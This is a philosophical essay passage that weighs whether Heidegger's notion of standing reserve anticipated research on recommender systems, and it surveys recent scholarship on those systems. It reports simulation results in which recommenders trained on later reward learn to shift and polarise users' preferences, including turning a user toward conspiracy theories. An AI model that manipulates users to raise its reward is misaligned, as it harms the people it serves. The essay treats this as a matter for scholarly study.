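Heidegger said roughly the same thing about people as about rivers, forests and coal, which is that they become standing reserve. The Rhine becomes standing reserve when engineers build a power plant on it, although a river has no wants. Becoming standing reserve therefore cannot require a change in wants, or most of Heidegger's examples would be wrong.

He also gave no conditions. His claim that modern technology makes everything appear as stock, even if true, doesn't make it any more or less likely that a recommender trained on later reward will polarise its simulated users while a myopic one in the same environment does not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the experiments neither support nor undermine his claim, and the opposite result wouldn't have either.

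Heidegger offers neither a mechanism nor a comparison, and the missing comparison is the more serious problem for the claim that he predicted the result. Doctors could predict that smokers would get lung cancer more often than non-smokers long before they understood how smoke damages cells, but they needed a comparison between the two groups to do it.

This case fits the 1954 essay better than the later lectures. In Athens Heidegger treated people as a special problem because, unlike coal, they disrupt calculation. Even in 1954 he held that people are never *mere* standing reserve, since they take part in the ordering. So the charge that he said the same thing about everything is a little unfair. But the first exception concerns whether planners can forecast people, and the second concerns people's role in treating things as stock, so neither has much to do with what people want.

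Heidegger might not have wanted credit for predicting the result. Polt reports that, in letters about the Athens lecture, Heidegger agreed with the philosopher Hannah Arendt that calculating the future abolishes the real future, which comes towards people instead of from them.

### Whether a penalty is more ordering

If a penalty can stop a recommender from changing people, that seems to be evidence against the view that design can't help. Heideggerians can reply that the penalty is itself an example of technological ordering.

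Heidegger's texts support the view that he would expect a problem with control to produce more control. He calls regulating and securing "the chief characteristics of the challenging revealing", and in *The Turning* he says that technology keeps looking like "a means in the hands of man", while people are in fact being ordered to assist it. Polt concludes that no act of will can break this regime, because such an act would only continue the effort to control things. Sanderson's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* gives the example of people who object to felling trees in a state park by arguing that hikers enjoy them. They save the trees only by giving them another use, as a supply of leisure.

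The reply is surprisingly accurate about Carroll and colleagues' penalty. To use the penalty, a company has to forecast how each user's preferences would have developed without the recommender. It therefore ends up modelling its users more thoroughly than before, and it treats their natural preferences as another quantity to keep within limits.

The reply works less well for remedies that take something away. A company that makes its recommender myopic stops counting later rewards, and one that switches to a chronological feed can stop forecasting its users' clicks. A Heideggerian could answer that the posts in a chronological feed still stand by, ready to be scrolled through. But if that counts as ordering, it is hard to imagine a feed, or even a public library, that would not.

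Even where the reply succeeds, it implies that Heidegger didn't predict the technical result. If a recommender that changes its users and one that doesn't are both ordering them, then his claim doesn't depend on whether anyone's preferences change, and he can't also have foretold that they would. His defenders can say that he expected technology to change what people want, but then a working penalty counts against his view that human action can't counter the danger. Otherwise they have to say that he was concerned with something else, which is truer to the texts.

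But it leaves out a difference that users would care about. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the original Bob hates the conspiracy theories that the system could teach him to love. He would care a lot about which of the two systems he got, even though both belong to the same age of technology.

Heidegger also saw some value in practical steps, writing that people can foster what might save them "here and now and in little things". Sanderson takes him to recommend a free relationship with technology, which in everyday terms means being as free to ignore a notification as to check it. A designer could help people achieve this, or at least avoid obstructing it.

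### The case that he described the setting

On a more modest view, Heidegger described the conditions in which people build such systems and see nothing odd about them, and others worked out what the systems would then do. Before training begins, someone has to decide to treat a thousand people watching videos as a click rate, and to raise it. Technical researchers mostly start from that decision and work out what follows. Heidegger asks how the decision could come to seem so natural that nobody remembers making it, so the two accounts needn't compete.

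This view also helps explain why he insists that nobody is in charge. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, no one instructed the learners to sacrifice present reward, and the reward never changed. An engineer who only wanted to tune a recommender more efficiently could produce the same effect without noticing.

But the incentive doesn't depend on the setting. Krueger and colleagues' cooperation test has no users, yet it still contains an incentive to give up reward now for more later. Carroll and colleagues' theorem would cover even a piano tutor who is fond of the pupil, if the tutor plans far enough ahead. Treating people as stock isn't enough to create the incentive either. A company could see its users entirely that way and still run a myopic recommender with no outer loop, and training would then give the recommender no credit for changing anyone.

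The setting might explain how common such systems are. Many companies measure engagement, and few would accept a penalty that reduced it by 30%, as Carroll and colleagues' penalty did in simulation. But profit explains this too. Anders, Galbraith and Zuboff all give that explanation, which Heidegger rejects in the Bremen lectures.

Choosing between the two explanations would require a case where they lead to different predictions, such as a public broadcaster with no advertising to sell. If its engineers also set out to maximise viewing time, and nobody there thought the choice needed a reason, that would be some evidence for Heidegger, though not conclusive, since a broadcaster may need good viewing figures to defend its budget. Until somebody looks, the claim that he described the setting is the most defensible of the three, largely because it credits him only with describing why people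 might build a recommender like Evans and Kasirzadeh's, and not with predicting how it would behave.

### Recent writing on recommenders

Heidegger scholars and computer scientists mostly don't read each other, even if Heidegger described the setting and computer scientists found the mechanism. *Heidegger's Questioning After Technology* suggests that philosophers of technology, now occupied with AI and big data, increasingly leave Heidegger out. Several who write about recommenders do rely on other thinkers instead.

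In *The Behavioral Code*, de Jong and Prey (2022) rely on Feenberg, a critic of Heidegger, who uses "technical code" for the social assumptions built into a technology's design. They argue that the technical code of recommenders is behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies what people do and avoids talk of their minds. Recommenders treat individuals as "users" whose preferences one can predict from past behaviour, and de Jong and Prey think this promotes an impoverished view of human beings. They note that no experiment can falsify behaviourism, because it is a framework that people presuppose. The same is true of enframing. But like Feenberg, they think designers can change a technical code, and they mention a news aggregator from the MIT Media Lab that lets users filter their feeds with sliders, for instance from left-wing to right-wing sources.

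De Jong and Prey cite Zuboff and several textbooks on recommender design, but none of the simulations of preference change. This is a pity, because the simulations complicate their argument. Evans and Kasirzadeh's example of Alice and Bob, two students with identical clicks and different interests, assumes that people have interests their clicks don't reveal. Researchers who study preference change have therefore already abandoned the part of behaviourism that de Jong and Prey criticise most, even if the recommenders they study still rely on it.

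Brown makes a philosophical argument for almost the same point. If someone watches a video for twelve seconds, the recommender will probably offer more like it. Brown lists six explanations for those twelve seconds, including that the viewer enjoyed the video, hated it, or had stopped scrolling because a spouse was talking. Brown is concerned with authenticity, which depends partly on acting on desires one endorses on reflection. As evidence that people often don't, Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time without being paid to. The limits cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

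Brown mentions Heidegger only in passing, for the idea that people can lose themselves by acting as members of a herd, and is much more hopeful than he was. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and playlists with that theme. On Brown's account, the recommendations prompted a question that she then answered for herself. A system that explained its choices would make this safer, since people now have to guess why something was recommended and may draw false conclusions about who they are. House's case also shows a difficulty in measuring preference shifts, because her choices probably changed, but she would say she had discovered a preference rather than acquired one.

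Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, comes closer to Heidegger in substance without citing him. Machidon argues that recommenders reshape preferences as well as reflecting them, that they reduce people to measurable dimensions, and that building ethical principles into algorithms is necessary but not enough. Machidon relies on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and on Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, who worried that people would come to define themselves in terms a computer could process. In the conclusion, however, Machidon calls AI "a tool designed and controlled by human hands", the very view Heidegger wrote his essay against. Machidon discusses technical methods for aligning AI with human values, but not the experiments on when a recommender learns to change its users, which would have been the best available support for the claim that recommenders reshape preferences.

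Wyatt Graham does apply Heidegger directly, in an essay for the magazine Mere Orthodoxy. Graham follows the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who calls the smartphone a *Gestell*, and argues that social media teach people to see themselves as products. Influencers sell their marriages and holidays as lifestyles, and Graham cites a 2023 survey in which around 60% of Generation Z wanted to be influencers. The example is promising because wanting to be an influencer is a preference that suits the platforms very well. It links how people see themselves to what they want, which Heidegger's own examples rarely do. But a single survey can't show that the platforms created the wish, and Graham doesn't discuss what any ranking algorithm rewards.

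The technical papers seem to neglect Heidegger in turn. Their definitions and experiments don't draw on him, and the philosophy they use tends to be recent work in English. Carroll and colleagues cite a paper on the moral status of manipulation, Ashton and Franklin cite work on hidden influence online, and the example of the unhappy poet comes from Parfit. This doesn't count against Heidegger, because researchers who had reached his conclusion without reading him would have supported it better than researchers who set out to illustrate it. But these researchers instead produced an account of when training rewards a system for changing people, which Heidegger never offered.
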